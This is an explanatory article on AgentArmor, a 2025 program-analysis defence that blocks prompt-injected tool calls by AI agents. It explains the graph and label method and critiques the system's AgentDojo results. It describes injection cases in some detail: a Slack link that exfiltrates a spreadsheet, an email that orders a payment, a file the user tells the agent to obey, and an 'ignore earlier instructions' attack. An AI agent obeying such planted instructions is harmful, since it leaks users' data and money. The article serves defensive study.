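# AgentArmor: checking an AI agent's actions for prompt injection with program analysis

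## Prompt injection and program analysis before AgentArmor

AgentArmor is a security system for AI agents, which are programs that let a large language model choose and operate software tools for a user. Nine researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance published it in August 2025. It guards against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. AgentArmor treats the record of what an agent has read and done as a computer program, and applies the kind of checks that compiler writers and security researchers have been developing since the 1970s.

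### How an agent works and how an attacker takes it over

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent as a loop. It starts with the developer's system prompt, which sets out the agent's role and tools, and a request from the user. The model may write out a thought about what to do next, though some commercial models hide this step and some agents skip it. The model then names a tool, such as one for reading files or sending email, and fills in its parameters. The tool runs, its output (called an observation) joins the text the model has already seen, and the loop repeats. The agent runtime trace is the ordered record of prompts, thoughts, tool calls and observations.

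The agent becomes vulnerable when the observation joins the rest of the model's input. The model processes it all as one stretch of text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. If an email in the inbox contains an order to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the model may carry it out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives through content the agent fetches rather than being typed in directly.

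*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024), a short paper from the security company Invariant Labs, describes a less obvious attack. A user asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send back a Slack message summarizing the five most negative comments. An attacker has submitted feedback containing an instruction to include a link in the summary, with the whole spreadsheet encoded in the web address. The agent includes the link. Slack automatically fetches a preview of it, and that request sends the spreadsheet to the attacker's server before anyone clicks the link. The attack worked on two widely used agent systems, whose providers fixed the problem after the researchers told them.

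In that case the agent called exactly the tools the user wanted, in the expected order, and only part of one parameter came from the attacker. A defense that checks which tools an agent calls, but not where the contents of their parameters came from, would have let the message through.

### A program as a graph

Tracing where things came from is an old problem in ordinary software. Take a program of three lines:

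```
1   amount = read_invoice()
2   if amount < 100:
3       pay(amount)
```

A control flow graph shows the order in which the lines can run. An arrow leads from line 1 to line 2. Two arrows leave line 2, one to line 3 if the test succeeds and one to the end of the program if it fails. A data flow graph shows where each value goes. Line 1 produces the amount and both later lines use it, so arrows run from line 1 to lines 2 and 3.

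In 1987 Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, combined the two kinds of information in one structure, the program dependency graph (PDG). They wanted better compilers for vector and parallel machines, and they objected that the control flow graph fixes an order among operations even where the order makes no difference. The PDG keeps only data and control dependencies. A data dependency joins two statements if swapping them could leave a variable with the wrong value, as with lines 1 and 3. A control dependency joins a statement to the test that directly decides whether it runs, as with lines 3 and 2.

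The exact definition of control dependency uses post-dominance. A node W "post-dominates" a node V if every path from V to the end of the program passes through W. A node Y is control dependent on a node X if Y post-dominates every node between them on some path from X to Y, and Y does not post-dominate X. In the toy program, line 3 is control dependent on line 2. The first condition holds trivially because nothing lies between the two lines, and the second holds because a failed test skips line 3. Line 2 is not control dependent on line 1, since it runs whatever the invoice contains.

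The finished graph has three arrows: data from line 1 to line 2, data from line 1 to line 3, and control from line 2 to line 3. Following the arrows backwards from line 3 shows what influenced the payment. The invoice influenced it in two ways, by setting the amount and by determining whether the test passed. If line 3 were `pay(50)`, the direct data arrow would disappear, but the invoice would still determine whether the payment was made.

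No algorithm can always work out the exact conditions under which a line runs, so Ferrante and colleagues include every condition that might apply. A compiler's graph therefore tends to have too many arrows, and a security check built on it is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real connection. A graph of an agent's behavior does not necessarily have the same safety margin, because the links between one text and the next are a matter of interpretation.

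### Taint and ordered labels

The simplest security use of such links is taint tracking. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (2010), survey the version that works on a running program. It treats some data sources, such as user input, as untrusted and tracks which computations they affect. If the invoice is untrusted, the amount becomes tainted, and a rule can stop `pay` from running on a tainted amount.

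Taint is a single yes-or-no mark. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, had already given a more general scheme, in which every piece of data has a security class. The relation A → B holds when information of class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of a combination. A computation that takes inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ and stores the result in a place of class B is secure only if

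A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

With levels from unclassified up to top secret, ⊕ picks the higher one, so a summary of a secret file and an unclassified file is secret. Under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a single lowest class at or above both.

Denning also dealt with the `pay(50)` problem. Suppose b starts out nonzero and a program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Someone who looks at b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. One remedy, from Fenton's abstract machine, is to keep a label for the current branch. The machine merges each test's label into the branch label on entry, then counts the branch label as an input to every assignment inside the branch. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) described a check simple enough for most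 compilers to include, so that a program could pass or fail before it ran.

Sandhu explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) that the same mathematics protects secrets and guards against bad data. For secrets, the Bell-LaPadula model lets a program read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so secret information can't flow to a less secret level. The Biba model reverses these rules for integrity, meaning trustworthiness. Untrusted information must not reach trusted objects, and a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If one label served both purposes, a program could read and write only at its own level, so systems that need both secrecy and integrity use two independent labels, as AgentArmor does.

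Sandhu applies the write rule to programs but not to people. A person with a secret clearance can be trusted not to copy secrets into public files, but their text editor might be a Trojan horse that does so without their knowledge. An agent that has read a poisoned email is much like that editor, except that nobody tampered with its software.

These rules are difficult to apply to agents because the model reads everything in its context before each step. Under a strict reading of Denning's formula, every earlier text is therefore an input to every later action. One untrusted email would then give every later action low integrity, and a rule against untrusted influence would block most useful work. The designer can accept the lost tasks or try to determine which texts actually influenced a particular tool call.

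### AgentDojo

Judging that trade-off requires a test that counts both the tasks an agent fails to complete and the attacks that succeed. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, became a common choice, and the ByteDance team used it too. It simulates four settings in which an agent can call tools: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; an online bank; a travel agency; and the chat service Slack. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

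| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A banking case might pair a request to pay a bill with an injected instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible. The attacker's text appears somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an incoming email or a web page.

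For each task, a short piece of fixed code inspects the simulated environment after the run and checks, for example, whether the money was transferred. For user tasks it can also check the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present (benign utility), the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the attack, and the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved (the targeted attack success rate, or ASR).

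Their most effective single attack was a message telling the model that it had to do another task first. Against GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of mid-2024, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Using the wrong name for the user cut that to about 23%. In the Slack setting, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers there control a large part of what the tools return.

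The benchmark has since grown. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version, added workspace injections aimed at mass data theft, and the original project then adopted them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of user and injection tasks. Percentages from papers that used different versions are only roughly comparable.

### Earlier defenses, and an earlier trace analyzer

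Wang and colleagues sort the defenses that existed by 2025 into four families. Prompt-level defenses change the text around the model, for instance by putting delimiters around tool outputs. Fine-tuning defenses retrain the model to follow legitimate instructions over injected ones. Detection defenses check for signs of an injection, often by running a classifier over incoming text. System-level defenses constrain the agent's actions from outside the model. This last family includes AgentArmor, as well as CaMeL and Progent from earlier in 2025.

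Detectors performed poorly in the 2024 papers. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a classifier from the company ProtectAI raised so many false alarms that it badly hurt utility. Balunović and colleagues ran a ProtectAI detector on five rows of customer feedback, and it flagged a harmless comment with 99% confidence but missed the real injection. Five rows are too few to generalize from, but both tests produced false alarms.

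A crude system-level defense did better on AgentDojo. Before reading any untrusted data, the model picked the tools it would need and lost access to the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defense doesn't help when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, as in 17% of the cases and the Slack link attack. It also doesn't work when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

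The Invariant Labs proposal went further and is the closest forerunner of AgentArmor among these works. Balunović and colleagues place an analyzer between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the analyzer checks the trace so far (user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs) against developer-written rules. Each rule has variables and conditions. If the analyzer can match the variables to elements of the trace so that every condition holds, it raises an error and blocks the call. To stop the Slack attack, a rule forbids the output of a Google Sheets or Google Docs tool from flowing into a Slack message with link previews switched on, regardless of how the injection is worded.

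"Flow" here refers only to order, so the condition a → b holds whenever a came before b in the trace. A text cannot influence an action that preceded it, so the rule misses no real flow between the events it names. But it also fires when the spreadsheet had nothing to do with the message. Even a benign run of the feedback task breaks the Slack rule unless the agent turns previews off. The formal guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written, and some of their conditions can rely on fallible classifiers, such as a detector of personal information. The paper offers case studies but no benchmark scores, so it gives no measure of how many legitimate tasks the rules would block.

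Balunović and colleagues presented this as "an extension of program analysis" to AI agents. A year later, Wang and colleagues wrote that AgentArmor bridges the gap between language-model inference and static program analysis "for the first time". Their 56 references include AgentDojo, which three of the Invariant Labs paper's four authors also worked on, but not the Invariant Labs paper itself. The claim is wrong in its broad form, because Invariant Labs had already applied ideas from information-flow analysis to an agent's trace and blocked tool calls based on the result. "Static" is also a loose term here, since it classically means checking a program before it runs, and an agent's trace is produced only during the run.

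The Invariant Labs analyzer has no dependency graph and no labels that spread from one item to the next, and it cannot distinguish text that prompted a tool call from text that merely came earlier. AgentArmor tries to make that distinction by using a language model to identify which earlier texts prompted the call. It can therefore permit harmless calls that a rule based on order would block, but an attack can get through if the model misses the link between a malicious text and the call it prompted.

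## How AgentArmor turns a trace into a graph and blocks a tool call

AgentArmor intercepts each tool call a running agent makes before it runs. It adds the latest step to a graph of the run, labels the graph, and lets the tool run only if the labels pass a set of checks. Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that handles email. The user asks for the emails from Alex. One of them contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent responds by trying to call a payment tool, `create_trans`.

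### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this threat model is an outsider who never talks to the agent directly but can write things it will read, such as emails and web pages. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and roughly how it reasons, and can keep trying over several rounds. The threat model does not give the attacker any knowledge of AgentArmor itself.

The defender is whoever runs the agent. They can inspect its thoughts, tool choices and parameters before a tool runs. They don't control what the user types or what arrives in the inbox, and they can't predict how an attacker will word an injection.

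Wang and colleagues assume that tools behave as their specifications describe, so malicious tool code and tools that misreport their output are out of scope. AgentArmor is meant for cases where a trustworthy tool returns malicious content, such as an email containing a prompt injection. The researchers also assume that nobody has planted a backdoor in the model or poisoned its training data, though the model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

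### Building the graph

The graph constructor first builds a control flow graph, with a node for each system prompt, user prompt, model call, thought, tool and observation. A tool call also gets one node for the tool's name and one for each parameter, so the graph can show that the choice of tool came from one text and a parameter from another. Some arrows show only the order of events. Others, called control dependencies, run from a prompt or observation to the name of the tool it caused the agent to choose.

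AgentArmor next builds a data flow graph. This graph leaves out the model calls and thoughts, and adds nodes for files, databases and other data that the tools access. Arrows run from a parameter into its tool and from the tool to its observation. Data dependencies connect related pieces of data, such as a folder and the files inside it, or a user prompt and the parameter it supplied. AgentArmor runs its checks on the PDG, which combines these data arrows with the control dependencies.

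The PDG has no node for the model. If it did, every text would lead into that node and every action would lead out of it, which would bring back the problem with applying Denning's rule strictly. AgentArmor instead draws arrows directly from particular texts to particular tool names and parameters, so it needs a way to decide where those arrows belong.

### Finding the cause of a tool call

AgentArmor gives that decision to a second language model, the dependency analyzer. The analyzer receives the user's request, the observations so far, the agent's latest thought and the action it proposes. It returns a short explanation and a list of the texts that caused the action, which may be the user prompt, one or more observations, or both.

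Its instructions use a hotel booking as an example. Suppose the user asks the agent to book a room, and an observation tells it to cancel one. The control dependency for booking a room comes from the user prompt, and the one for canceling a room comes from the observation. If the agent searches for available rooms, that control dependency also comes from the user prompt, even though the user never mentioned a search, because the agent may need to search before it can book.

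Under its instructions, the analyzer must also avoid confusing control with data, so it must not draw a control dependency from an observation that only filled in a parameter. For example, when a user asks for a lunch booking on today's calendar, the agent may first look up the date. The user prompt caused the booking, and the observation containing the date only filled in a parameter.

Wang and colleagues list seven patterns of reasoning that the analyzer has to handle:

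| Pattern | Example | Source of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct user request | Book lunch for two at a named restaurant | The user gives the action and its details |
| Indirect execution | Look up today's date in order to list today's events | The user's request implies the extra step |
| Parameterized execution | Send a reminder to the attendee of yesterday's meeting | The user gives the action, and a tool output gives the recipient |
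| Functional execution | Book the hotel with the highest rating | The user gives the action, and the model works out the hotel from a list of ratings |
| Conditional execution | Reschedule a pickup if the flight is over two hours late, otherwise confirm it | The user sets the condition, and a tool output settles it |
| Transfer execution | Deploy a code repository by following its README file | The user tells the agent to follow instructions in another text |
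| Multiple source execution | Save a document to the cloud when both the user and a system notice call for it | Two sources call for the same action |

The conditional case shows how much AgentArmor's control dependency differs from the one in compiler theory. In an ordinary PDG, the choice of tool would have a control dependency on the flight's status, because a different status would have led to a different call. Wang and colleagues want a data dependency instead. The reason given in the analyzer's instructions is that the observation affects only the parameter. That is true of the example in the instructions, where the agent calls the same tool either way, but not of the flight, where the status determines which of two tools the agent calls.

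A control dependency in AgentArmor is therefore closer to a record of who gave the order. Someone who can fake the flight's status can make the agent reschedule the pickup, and no control dependency will lead back to the fake status. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. The attacker can choose only between actions that the user named, though, which limits the damage.

Transfer execution is harder because the user has handed over authority. The August 2025 version of the paper describes a more detailed graph of the agent's reasoning, in which a "permission" arrow from the user prompt to the README represents this transfer of authority. But the permission covers the whole document, so it does not distinguish the README author's instructions from a line inserted by an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in August that AgentArmor could not distinguish them either.

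The analyzer's evidence may also be incomplete or malicious. In one example, an observation contains an order to upload a private key file, and the agent then calls an upload tool. The analyzer connects the two by interpreting the agent's thought, which is not always available. The analyzer also reads the attacker's text, and *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) points out that this text can manipulate it into naming the wrong cause.

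### Filling in what the trace leaves out

A trace records a tool's inputs and outputs but not its other effects. For example, when an agent calls `git_clone` to copy a code repository, the trace contains the repository's web address and perhaps a message that copying has finished, but it doesn't record the new folder on the disk.

The property registry supplies the missing part. Its entry for each tool lists the parameters, return values, and any hidden inputs or side effects, along with how these connect. For `git_clone`, the entry records that the parameter `repo_url` leads to a new folder, `local_repo`. AgentArmor adds the folder to the graph and connects it to the files inside. If the agent later opens a README from that folder, AgentArmor can use the graph to trace the text back to the web address in `repo_url`.

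The folder also inherits security labels. In the August text, `local_repo` inherits them from itself, which is evidently a slip for `repo_url`. A web address typed by the user has high integrity, so on that reading the folder would too, even if strangers wrote every file in it. The user's choice of repository is a reasonable basis for copying it, but it doesn't make the contents safe to follow as instructions.

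The registry has default labels as well:

| Item | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | High | High |
| Tool parameter | High | Mid |
| Tool output | Low | Mid |
| Data | Low | Mid |

A more detailed scheme assigns labels based on where a tool comes from. Tool names and parameters always have high integrity. A tool's output has low integrity if the tool is external and public, mid integrity if it is either external and official or internal and public, and high integrity if it is internal and trusted. An external tool's name and parameters have mid secrecy and its output has low secrecy, while an internal tool's name, parameters and output all have high secrecy.

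Labeling data by the tool that returned it can go wrong with email. A company might reasonably class its own mail system as internal and trusted, but then every message in the inbox would be labeled high integrity, even one an attacker sent to trigger a payment. The label on an email should depend on who wrote it rather than who runs the mail server.

Writing all these entries by hand would take a lot of work, so Wang and colleagues automate much of it. Before deployment, an automatic labeler reads each tool's description. It determines whether each parameter is data itself or a reference to data stored elsewhere, whether the tool reads or writes that data, and how the output depends on the inputs. It then rates the risk of leaks and dangerous actions and assigns labels.

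During a run, a language model does the same job for tools and data that have no entry yet. It may save a new tool's entry for later runs, after a verification step that the August text does not describe. A mistake in a saved entry can affect every later run that uses the tool, unlike a mistake by the dependency analyzer, which affects the call under review.

### Labels and checks

The type system labels the graph and checks the labels. Each node has a security type, which consists of its confidentiality and integrity labels, and a rule type, which holds any extra conditions. The August version also had a trust type, for the domain a node came from. An extra condition might let the agent email a file only if the recipient's address ends in a particular domain and the file's confidentiality is below a set level. If a call breaks such a condition, AgentArmor can reject the call, substitute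 a redacted version or flag it for review. In the November 2025 version, the components that label and check the graph are called the "graph annotator" and "graph inspector".

The registry provides labels for some nodes, and the rest take theirs from the nodes that lead into them. A node with one incoming arrow copies its source. A node with several takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. With C for confidentiality, I for integrity, and u ranging over the nodes that lead into v:

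C(v) = max C(u) and I(v) = min I(u).

AgentArmor then checks each node against its own conditions, and each arrow u → v against two requirements:

C(u) ≤ C(v) and I(u) ≥ I(v).

The first protects secrets, as in the Bell-LaPadula model, and the second protects integrity, as in the Biba model.

A node that inherits both labels always passes the arrow check, because its confidentiality is at least as high as that of every source and its integrity is no higher than that of any source. An arrow can fail only where the registry fixed the receiving node's label in advance. So if the registry gives a tool name high integrity, only high-integrity text may cause the agent to call that tool.

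### The payment, step by step

We can now work through the email run in nine steps. We assume the user prompt has high integrity and mid confidentiality, and everything else has the default labels.

| Step | What happens | Labels and links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for Alex's emails | User prompt: high integrity, mid confidentiality |
| 2 | The agent chooses the tool for reading email | Tool name: high integrity, high confidentiality. Control dependency from the user prompt |
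| 3 | The agent fills in Alex's name | Parameter: high integrity, mid confidentiality. Data dependency from the user prompt |
| 4 | AgentArmor checks the call | Both links start from a high-integrity source, so the tool may run |
| 5 | The tool reads the mailbox | Mailbox, added from the registry: low integrity, mid confidentiality |
| 6 | The emails come back, one with an order to pay | Observation: low integrity, mid confidentiality |
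| 7 | The agent chooses `create_trans` | Tool name: high integrity, high confidentiality. Control dependency from the observation |
| 8 | The agent takes the payment details from the email | Parameters: high integrity, mid confidentiality. Data dependencies from the observation |
| 9 | AgentArmor checks the call | The source has low integrity and the tool name requires high, so AgentArmor blocks the payment |

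The call fails on integrity, and the control dependency in step 7 is enough to block it. Confidentiality doesn't contribute to the block, because the observation has mid confidentiality and may flow into a tool name with a high label or a parameter with a mid one.

That dependency exists only because the analyzer correctly identified the email as the cause. If it had named the user prompt instead, the choice of `create_trans` would have passed, and only the data dependencies in step 8 could still have blocked the call. It is less clear whether they should block it, because harmless tasks produce them too.

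### A harmless reminder

In the parameterized example, the user asks the agent to send a reminder to the attendee of yesterday's meeting. The agent calls `retrieve_meeting_attendees` and passes the contact details it returns to `send_reminder`, so an observation supplies the recipient for the action the user chose.

AgentArmor records separate links for the choice of tool and for the recipient, so an operator can require that a trusted source chose `send_reminder` and still accept a less trusted source for the recipient. If AgentArmor recorded only that the user prompt and the observation had both influenced the call, it would have to merge their labels into one with low integrity, and the reminder would look as suspicious as the payment.

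Under the default labels, the control dependency passes because it runs from a high-integrity user prompt to a high-integrity tool name. The data dependency fails because it runs from a low-integrity observation to a recipient parameter that requires high integrity, so AgentArmor blocks the reminder. Labeling by tool source helps only if the attendee tool is internal and trusted, since a mid-integrity output would still fail the check.

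Applied literally, these defaults would also block the hotel booking in the table of patterns and most tasks in which an agent looks something up and then uses it. *Review of Control-Flow Integrity Solutions for Agents*, a June 2026 blog post, takes this literal reading and describes AgentArmor as blocking any call with a parameter that traces back to a low-integrity source. Wang and colleagues say the arrow check applies to every link and make no exception for data.

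This result is probably unintended. The analyzer is carefully instructed not to treat a looked-up date as the cause of a booking, which would be pointless if the data dependency blocked the booking anyway. To be usable, a deployment would have to give many parameters lower integrity requirements than the default or enforce the integrity check less strictly on data dependencies.

Either change lets the reminder through but also makes more attacks possible. Someone who can edit the attendee record can redirect the reminder. The Slack attack that Invariant Labs described would also pass the integrity check, because the user did ask for the message and the attacker supplied only a link inside it.

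Confidentiality labels might still stop the Slack message. If the spreadsheet tool is internal, its output has a high confidentiality label, while a message parameter for Slack, an external tool, has only a mid label. But the summary the user asked for comes from the same spreadsheet, so AgentArmor would block the summary too. A rule against link previews, like the one Invariant Labs wrote, would separate the two cases.

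## What the versions of the paper measured, August to November 2025

Wang and colleagues ran AgentArmor on AgentDojo to measure how many attacks it stopped and how much it reduced the agent's useful work. In August 2025 they reported that it stopped nearly all attacks but that the agent completed far fewer tasks in banking and Slack. In September they reported that useful work fell by one percentage point overall. Most of that apparent improvement probably comes from a change in how they measured useful work.

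### Four metrics and a judge

The paper uses four percentages.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks |
| Utility | Completed user tasks ÷ all user tasks |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Attacks correctly blocked ÷ attacks that would have succeeded |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Harmless runs wrongly blocked ÷ harmless runs |

The true positive rate leaves out every injection that the model ignored on its own. It therefore measures how often AgentArmor stops an agent that has already fallen for an attack, and it links the two attack success rates:

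ASR with AgentArmor = ASR without it × (1 − TPR).

If 50 of 100 attacks work on the unprotected agent and AgentArmor catches 90% of those, 5 get through. The August results for the individual settings fit this calculation almost exactly, so the calculation is a useful check on the other numbers.

All of these measurements require deciding which attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues consider AgentDojo's own check of the simulated environment too rigid. If an attacker wants the agent to forward all the user's unread emails, they say, AgentDojo records a failed attack when the agent misses a single email, misspells the attacker's address, or forwards everything but skips a later step, such as deleting the logs.

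They used a language model as the judge instead. It reads the system prompt, the user's request, the injected text and the list of the agent's actions, then picks one of four labels: the attack failed, the agent carried out only some of the steps, the agent carried out the steps with wrong parameters, or the attack fully succeeded.

The objection to AgentDojo's check is reasonable, since an attack that sends a user's emails to a stranger does harm even if one email is missing. But a language-model judge reads the injection directly, with only a warning in its instructions not to be misled, so the injection could affect its verdict. Debenedetti and colleagues had wanted to avoid this risk. The appendix describing the judge also doesn't specify whether the two kinds of partial attack count as successes in the results, a choice that could change every metric except utility.

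### The August figures

For the August tests, the agents ran on GPT-4o and the dependency analyzer ran on Doubao-1.5, one of ByteDance's own models.

| Setting | Utility without → with AgentArmor | ASR without → with AgentArmor | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 49.36% → 46.98% | 23.03% → 2.56% | 88.89% | 4.51% |
| Banking | 78.99% → 41.30% | 54.35% → 6.52% | 88.00% | 1.59% |
| Travel | 67.11% → 65.04% | 6.39% → 0.07% | 98.94% | 2.85% |
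| Slack | 65.69% → 11.76% | 78.43% → 1.96% | 97.50% | 13.64% |
| Overall | 63.48% → 56.78% | 16.66% → 1.16% | 95.75% | 3.66% |

Attacks became much rarer in every setting. Utility hardly moved in the workspace and travel settings, but it nearly halved in banking and collapsed in Slack. The overall row conceals most of this, with a loss of less than seven points. If we weight the four settings by AgentDojo's original case counts (240, 144, 140 and 105), the averages look quite different:

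| Overall figure | As printed | Weighted by AgentDojo's 629 cases |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without AgentArmor | 16.66% | 35.7% |
| ASR with AgentArmor | 1.16% | 2.8% |
| Utility without AgentArmor | 63.48% | 62.8% |
| Utility with AgentArmor | 56.78% | 43.8% |

The loss of utility is now 19 points. The unprotected agent also looks about twice as vulnerable as the printed average suggests.

We can infer a likely explanation from the percentages. The attack and utility rates match whole numbers of runs out of 102 for Slack, 138 for banking and 547 for the workspace. The Slack and banking counts are close to AgentDojo's own. The workspace count fits the later, larger benchmark of over 900 pairs that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes. If the travel setting contributed about 1,460 runs, pooling all the runs reproduces the whole overall row to within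 a few hundredths of a percentage point.

In this reconstruction, nearly two-thirds of the runs came from travel, the one setting where attacks rarely worked and AgentArmor had little to block. Perhaps the team tried about ten attacks there and only one elsewhere. With travel cut to 140 runs and the other reconstructed counts unchanged, utility would fall from 58% to 45%. That 13-point loss is smaller than the 19-point one but still about twice the printed loss.

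The overall true positive rate, printed as 95.75%, has a related fault. It matches an average over all runs, but the rate is defined as an average over successful attacks. The overall attack success rates imply that AgentArmor missed 7% of successful attacks (1.16 ÷ 16.66), so its true positive rate would be about 93%.

The text beside the table reports different results, with an attack success rate of 0%, a true positive rate of 82.07% and a false positive rate above 30%. The two sets of results can't describe the same experiment. One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the errors is that the dependency analyzer often mishandled conditional requests. It treated the observation that showed whether the condition was met as the source of the command, so AgentArmor blocked actions the user had asked for.

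They also blame AgentDojo's strict check for some false positives. If AgentArmor interrupts an attack that would have stayed incomplete, AgentDojo doesn't count an attack, so the block becomes a false positive. This explanation works only if AgentDojo's check labeled those runs, so the text may come from an experiment that predates the language-model judge. If so, some of the drop in false positives from above 30% to below 4% came from relabeling the runs rather than from improving AgentArmor.

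### Why the September loss was so small

The September version reports that AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility fell from 73% to 72%. The abstract of the November version gives the same 3% attack success rate and one-point loss of utility. The September text also repeats some numbers from the August version, including the 95.75% true positive rate and the 629 test cases, although another passage gives the number of cases as more than 7,000.

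Wang and colleagues measured the September utility without attacks because AgentArmor aborts the whole run when it detects an injection, so the user's task fails along with the attacker's. In the September results for GPT-4o under attack, utility with AgentArmor was 48%.

The August figures almost certainly measured utility under attack. The Slack setting has only 21 user tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 21 gives 65.69%, whereas 67 attack runs out of 102 does. The utility losses in each setting also fit this reading. In Slack, 78.43% of attacks worked on the unprotected agent and AgentArmor blocked 97.50% of those, so it must have aborted about 76% of the runs, leaving at most 24% in which the agent could finish the user's task. In banking, it aborted about 48% of the runs. The workspace and travel settings had fewer successful attacks to interrupt and lost little utility.

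The change of measure probably explains most of the improvement between August and September. The August data give 44% or 45% when the travel runs have their normal weight, which is close to September's 48%, so AgentArmor doesn't seem to have become much better at preserving the user's task during an attack. This is an inference, because the team also revised the system and tested more attacks between the two versions.

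The no-attack figure is still useful because most runs of a real agent contain no injection, and for those an operator would want to compare 72% with 73%. The 48% matters where attackers are active, because an attacker who can't get the agent to send money can still stop it from working by sending an email that would have fooled it without AgentArmor. AgentArmor also has no defense against an injection that persuades the agent to stop, because its graph has no node for the decision to end a run. Wang and colleagues list this as future work.

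The system that Wang and colleagues tested can't have applied the default labels literally, or it would have lost far more than one point. Their September appendix suggests a more lenient arrangement. In the payment attack it describes, the tool name `create_trans` inherits low integrity from the email, so the mismatch between labels disappears. A rule written for that tool blocks the payment by forbidding the call if a parameter has low or mid integrity and the agent's job is limited to email. If only risky tools have such rules, the agent can send a reminder to an address it looked up. The scores would then depend on the rules as well as the graph, and another operator's rules could produce different scores.

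### Nine attacks and five models

In September, Wang and colleagues also tested nine types of attack on GPT-4o. Several were variants of AgentDojo's message telling the model to do another task first, some of which used the wrong name for the model or the user. Others gave the command directly, exploited knowledge of the agent's tools or told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. AgentArmor caught an average of 93% of successful attacks. Its false positive rate averaged 2.6% and never exceeded 4%.

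The printed average attack success rates are 28% without AgentArmor and 4% with it. If AgentArmor caught 93% of the successful attacks, the rate should have fallen to about 2%. The individual results quoted in the text don't explain the difference. They are 4% for the attack that used tool knowledge, 2% for the direct command and 0% for the instruction to ignore earlier ones, so the other six attacks would have to average 5% for the mean to reach 4%. But AgentArmor caught at least 91% of the attacks in that group, so they would have had to succeed more than half the time on the unprotected agent. That would put the average without AgentArmor at 37% or more, well above the printed 28%. The 4% therefore looks too high, while the headline fall from 41% to 3% agrees well with a 93% detection rate.

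A comparison of five models gives yet another figure for GPT-4o.

| Model | ASR with AgentArmor | Utility with AgentArmor, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.03% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 71.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models with robust safety training work better with AgentArmor, but the attack figures don't support this, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 had fewer successful attacks than either OpenAI model. Claude and the OpenAI models did score higher on utility, but a model that fails many tasks without any defense will also fail them with AgentArmor. Wang and colleagues call 41.7% and 58.1% "utility degradation", though these appear to be the utility scores themselves. The comparison does show that AgentArmor can run with models from four other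 companies without retraining them. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

None of the nine attacks targets the dependency analyzer. In August, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could write an injection that confuses the analyzer's reasoning and produces false dependencies. The September version describes AgentArmor as "insensitive to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. But an appendix to that version, comparing ways of finding dependencies, marks AgentArmor's method of using a language model as not resistant to adaptive attacks. The benchmark can't show which claim is right because its attackers don't know that AgentArmor is there.

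### When the user asks the agent to obey a document

Detection rates were high except for direct commands, where AgentArmor caught only 40% of the successful attacks. Few direct commands succeeded even without AgentArmor, which lowered their success rate from 4% to 2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to transfer execution.

They checked all of AgentArmor's failures by hand and found that most had this cause. In one, the user asks the agent to read a file called `landlord-notices.txt` and follow its instructions precisely. The attacker has put a command in the file, and AgentArmor lets the agent carry it out because the user authorized the file's instructions.

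This may also explain why the detection rate for direct commands was so low. A plain command rarely gets GPT-4o to abandon the user's task. It succeeds much more often when the user has already told the model to obey the text around it, and those are the runs in which AgentArmor trusts the text. More deceptive attacks also succeed in ordinary tasks, where AgentArmor can catch them, so their detection rates are higher.

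AgentArmor has a setting that forbids transfer execution. Turning it on helps AgentArmor catch more attacks, and fewer succeed. But the agent also completes fewer legitimate tasks and AgentArmor raises more false alarms, because some users want the agent to work through a list of instructions in a file. An operator whose agents never need to do that could turn the setting on with little downside. For everyone else, Wang and colleagues propose a future check on whether each instruction fits the user's original request. That might catch an order to send money hidden in a software installation guide. It would be less reliable on the landlord's file, where the user might expect a request for payment.

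### Time, tokens and the missing code

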